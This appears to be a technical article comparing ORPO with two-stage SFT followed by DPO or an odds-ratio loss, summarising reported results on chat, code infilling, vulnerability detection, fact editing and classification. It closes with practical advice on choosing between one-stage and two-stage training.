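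In the same experiments, RRHF, SLiC-HF and CPO also have a supervised term in their losses, as ORPO does. DPO, IPO, KTO, SimPO and R-DPO (DPO with a length penalty) do not. The table gives the average LC win rate of each group.

| Starting model | Four losses with a supervised term | Five losses without one |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B after SFT | 11.8% | 15.8% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 24.4% | 26.2% |
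| Llama 3 8B after SFT | 11.9% | 17.3% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 28.9% | 39.0% |

With both Llama models, every loss without a supervised term beat every loss with one. With the Mistral models, the two groups overlap. For example, ORPO beat both IPO and KTO on the first Mistral model. The four losses with a supervised term also lack a reference model, but that can't fully explain their lower scores with Llama, because SimPO lacks one too and had the highest LC win rate in all four settings.

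The gap was widest for Llama 3 Instruct, where ORPO improved the LC win rate by 2.5 points and DPO improved it by 14.3. The chosen responses in that setting were the model's own, so it could learn little from imitating them. The groups of methods also differ in other ways, such as the hinge loss in RRHF and SLiC-HF, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the direct test by Gorbatovski and colleagues.

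### The case for adding the losses together

A theoretical argument also supports ORPO. *Understanding Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning* (2024) argues that training on two objectives in sequence is suboptimal because each phase ignores the other's objective, so the model can miss a solution that is good for both.

For example, suppose a model has two parameters, x and y, which both start at 0. The first loss is (x − 1)², and the second is (x + y − 2)². Gradient descent on the first loss takes the model to (1, 0). Gradient descent on the second then takes it to (1.5, 0.5), where the first loss is no longer zero. Training on the sum of the losses takes the model to (1, 1), where both are zero.

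The argument is sound if the goal is to make both losses low. The paper studies DPO followed by SFT on a different dataset, as happens when a developer keeps training a finished chat model. In that order, forgetting the first objective means losing the learned preferences, which is an obvious harm. More commonly, SFT comes first, and the model forgets how to match the SFT answers closely. A developer has little reason to mind that if the new answers are better, and in the UltraFeedback comparison they were much better according to the judge.

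Separate stages also have the advantage that each can use its own learning rate, whereas a summed loss has to use one rate for both objectives. After SFT at 6 × 10⁻⁶, the odds term worked best at 5 × 10⁻⁷, one-twelfth of that rate.

Still, one-stage training may work well with a different loss. In *Triple Preference Optimization*, Saeidi, Verma and colleagues (2024) used three responses per prompt. Their supervised term trains the model to imitate the best response, and their preference term compares the other two through a probability ratio without a reference model. They tested this against two-stage training on the same data, which applied SFT to the best response and then a preference loss to the other two. Their largest gains over DPO were 7.0 points on Arena-Hard and 19.0 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

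Those are best cases reported by the method's inventors, but they suggest that a summed loss can compete when the supervised term imitates a better response than the one in the preference pair. That fits the explanation that a weak imitation target limits ORPO's performance.

Saeidi and colleagues also write that attempts to skip SFT, such as ORPO, had not yet brought significant gains, citing the SimPO paper. But the ORPO scores in that paper come from models that had already been through SFT, so its only support for the claim is a remark that base models were a worse starting point.

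### How much SFT comes before the preference stage

The extra SFT stage can be small. In the runs by Gorbatovski and colleagues, SFT on 5% to 10% of UltraChat reached at least 95% of the LC win rate achieved with the full dataset. This was a large improvement over applying the preference losses directly to the base model.

Like ORPO, two-stage training can use preference pairs alone, without a second dataset for SFT. The odds term reached 24.1% after SFT on UltraFeedback's own chosen responses. After SFT on all of UltraChat, it reached 24.79% with β at its original value of 1.

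An epoch of SFT plus an epoch with the odds term also requires a reasonable amount of compute. If a forward pass on one response counts as 1 unit, this schedule takes 9 units per pair, compared with 11 for SFT and DPO and 12 for the two epochs that worked best for one-stage ORPO. One-stage ORPO takes less compute only if a single epoch is enough.

Some tasks benefit from much more SFT. *From SFT to RL* compared the methods on finding security flaws in C and C++ code. The test set has 985 pairs, each a vulnerable piece of code and its patched version. A model has to identify the flaw in the first and recognize that it is gone from the second. A language model checks the explanation against the known cause. All the trained models start from Qwen3-4B. GRPO, in the last row, is a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's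 average.

| Training | Both versions correct, one attempt | Both versions correct in at least one of eight attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None (Qwen3-4B) | 7.45% | 22.23% |
| SFT | 14.95% | 34.62% |
| SFT, then ORPO | 15.13% | 36.24% |
| SFT, then DPO | 16.94% | 40.30% |
| SFT, then GRPO | 21.08% | 47.01% |

ORPO gained 0.18 points over SFT on a single attempt, or fewer than two of the 985 pairs. DPO gained about 2 points and GRPO about 6.

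Whether DPO or ORPO scored higher depended on how much SFT came first. After one epoch of SFT, ORPO was ahead. Increasing SFT to five epochs produced relative improvements in the single-attempt score of 34.9% for DPO and 14.5% for ORPO, which put DPO ahead. If the table's models started from the five-epoch checkpoint, the scores with one epoch of SFT were about 12.6% for DPO and 13.2% for ORPO.

This makes sense if ORPO's supervised term mainly supplies SFT that the model hasn't had yet, since that helps an undertrained model and adds little to a well-trained one. However, DPO trained on pairs of answers sampled from the SFT model, while ORPO's pairs came from a much larger teacher, so the loss may not explain the whole difference.

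### Tasks with one right answer

ORPO compares better with DPO on tasks where the chosen response is simply correct. In *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains*, Erfanian, Troncoso and colleagues (2026) trained models to fill a gap in a source file, as a code editor's autocomplete does. The chosen response was the developer's real code, and the rejected response was a plausible version written by a stronger model with a mistake in it, such as a call to a method that doesn't exist. They trained on about 100,000 pairs and counted how often the output exactly matched the real code on a benchmark of 1,950 gaps.

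| Model | Before training | SFT on the chosen code | ORPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B Instruct | 45.9% | 58.7% | 59.7% | 13.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B Instruct | 42.9% | 61.7% | 62.4% | 24.2% |

ORPO and SFT were practically tied, since each score has a standard error of about 1.1 points. On each of eight other code completion tests, the two 7B models scored within two points of each other. With the 3B models, SFT scored higher on six of the eight.

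The odds term may have added so little because of how the pairs were built. In most of them, the correct and incorrect code are identical up to the invented name. At that point the model predicts the next token from the same context in both cases, so SFT already lowers the probability of the wrong token and an explicit penalty has little further effect. This applies much less to chat answers that differ from the first word.

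DPO left both models far worse than before training. Erfanian and colleagues attribute this to models writing past the end of the gap. DPO compares two completions that both stop in the right place, so it does little to teach the model when to stop, whereas SFT and ORPO train it to reproduce the ending. But overrunning the gap explains only a small part of the drop on this benchmark, so DPO must also have damaged the code itself. When the researchers cut each output to the correct number of lines, the 7B DPO model's score rose only from 24.2% to 25.8%, while the untrained model's rose from 42.9% to 48.8%.

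Erfanian and colleagues describe no SFT on the infilling task before DPO, so this was not a test of the usual two-stage sequence. They also describe no tuning of DPO's settings. Poor results from DPO alone are weak evidence about SFT followed by DPO, as another experiment shows. *Auto-Formulating Dynamic Programming Problems with Large Language Models* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to turn written descriptions into a type of optimization problem that is solved step by step. The model solved 9.1% of the problems before training, 18.9% after DPO alone, 34.1% after SFT alone and 40.2% after SFT followed by DPO. Because DPO alone improved on the starting model there, the collapse in code infilling may be partly due to unsuitable settings.

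A supervised term can also be useful after SFT when answers must be exact. *Edit Once, Update Everywhere* (2025) trains a model to accept a changed fact in one language and apply it in another. The paper compares DPO, CPO, KTO and ORPO as the phase after SFT. ORPO had the best average score, 86.41, and was particularly good at leaving unrelated facts unchanged. DPO made the SFT model worse, which the paper attributes to DPO's lack of a supervised term. This is the opposite of the result for chat models. The difference could lie in the target, because a model can improve on a mediocre explanation but not on a correct fact.

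For classification, the choice of loss may hardly matter. Feng and Yang (2026), in *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, trained the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 to decide whether two questions mean the same thing. They did not test ORPO, but they compared SFT, DPO and the two in sequence:

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| SFT | 89.87% |
| DPO | 89.46% |
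| 3 epochs of SFT, then DPO | 89.77% |
| 9 epochs of SFT, then DPO | 90.05% |

Each figure comes from a single run, and the whole range is 0.6 points. Feng and Yang suggest that DPO works without SFT here because its training signal is similar to SFT's. The formula supports this. With only two labels, a probability of p for the correct one leaves 1 − p for the other. Their version of DPO has no reference model, so with β = 1 the loss is −log σ(log(p/(1 − p))), which simplifies to −log p, the SFT loss. They used β = 0.2, which changes the size of the updates but not which label they favor. The near-tie is therefore expected with two labels, and it doesn't carry over to free-form answers.

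They also trained GPT-2 to continue Shakespeare's sonnets. The best gain from DPO was 0.28 points on a measure of overlap with the original text, about the same as the variation between random seeds. The model had at most 325 preference pairs to learn from, which is very few.

### Evidence on reliability

*Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU* (2026) reports that DPO alone often failed to beat SFT, while ORPO seemed to depend less on starting from an SFT model. ORPO was the slowest method per epoch in that study, probably because of the software or settings rather than the loss, since ORPO runs fewer forward passes than DPO.

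Depending less on SFT doesn't make ORPO safe to apply to any model. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) compared six methods and graded the models' answers in eight categories, from mathematics to roleplay. The averages were as follows:

| Training | SmolLM-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 4.84 | 6.33 |
| DPO | 4.70 | 6.45 |
| KTO | 4.70 | 6.31 |
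| SimPO | 4.59 | 6.62 |
| PPO | 4.94 | 6.23 |
| GRPO | 4.69 | 6.36 |
| ORPO | 4.70 | 2.12 |

ORPO's results were unremarkable on SmolLM, but the Llama model's scores fell sharply in all eight categories. The drop looks more like a failed run than a normal effect of the odds term, especially as the other five methods scored within 0.3 points of the starting model. The cause could be a learning rate suited to base models or a mistake in the chat format. Either would be easy to miss without comparing the trained model with the starting model.

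### Choosing between one stage and two

For a general chat assistant, it is better to run SFT on the chosen responses and then train with either DPO or the odds term alone. The odds term doesn't require a reference model, while DPO has more software support. One-stage ORPO is easier to set up. That can be worth a loss of quality in a quick prototype, but it is harder to justify for a model that many people will use.

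One-stage training is more promising when the chosen responses are much better than anything the model can write, for example when a stronger teacher wrote them. The model can then improve more through imitation before imitation becomes a limit. One-stage training is least promising when the model itself wrote the chosen responses, as with Llama 3 Instruct.

ORPO is a reasonable option when each prompt has one correct answer or when stopping in the right place is essential, but plain SFT should come first. SFT takes half as much compute per epoch as ORPO, needs no rejected responses, and did just as well in code infilling. If the SFT model still makes the kinds of mistakes found in the rejected responses, a preference stage is worth testing on a sample of problems that the developer can check automatically.

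A developer who already has an SFT model and wants to use ORPO on it should remove the supervised term. If the software has no option for this, a large λ should have nearly the same effect. Dividing the ORPO loss by λ gives L_SFT/λ + L_OR, so at λ = 10 the supervised term has a tenth of the odds term's weight. Adam largely cancels the effect of the loss's overall scale, but the learning rate still has to drop to about 5 × 10⁻⁷, the rate that worked best for the odds term alone.
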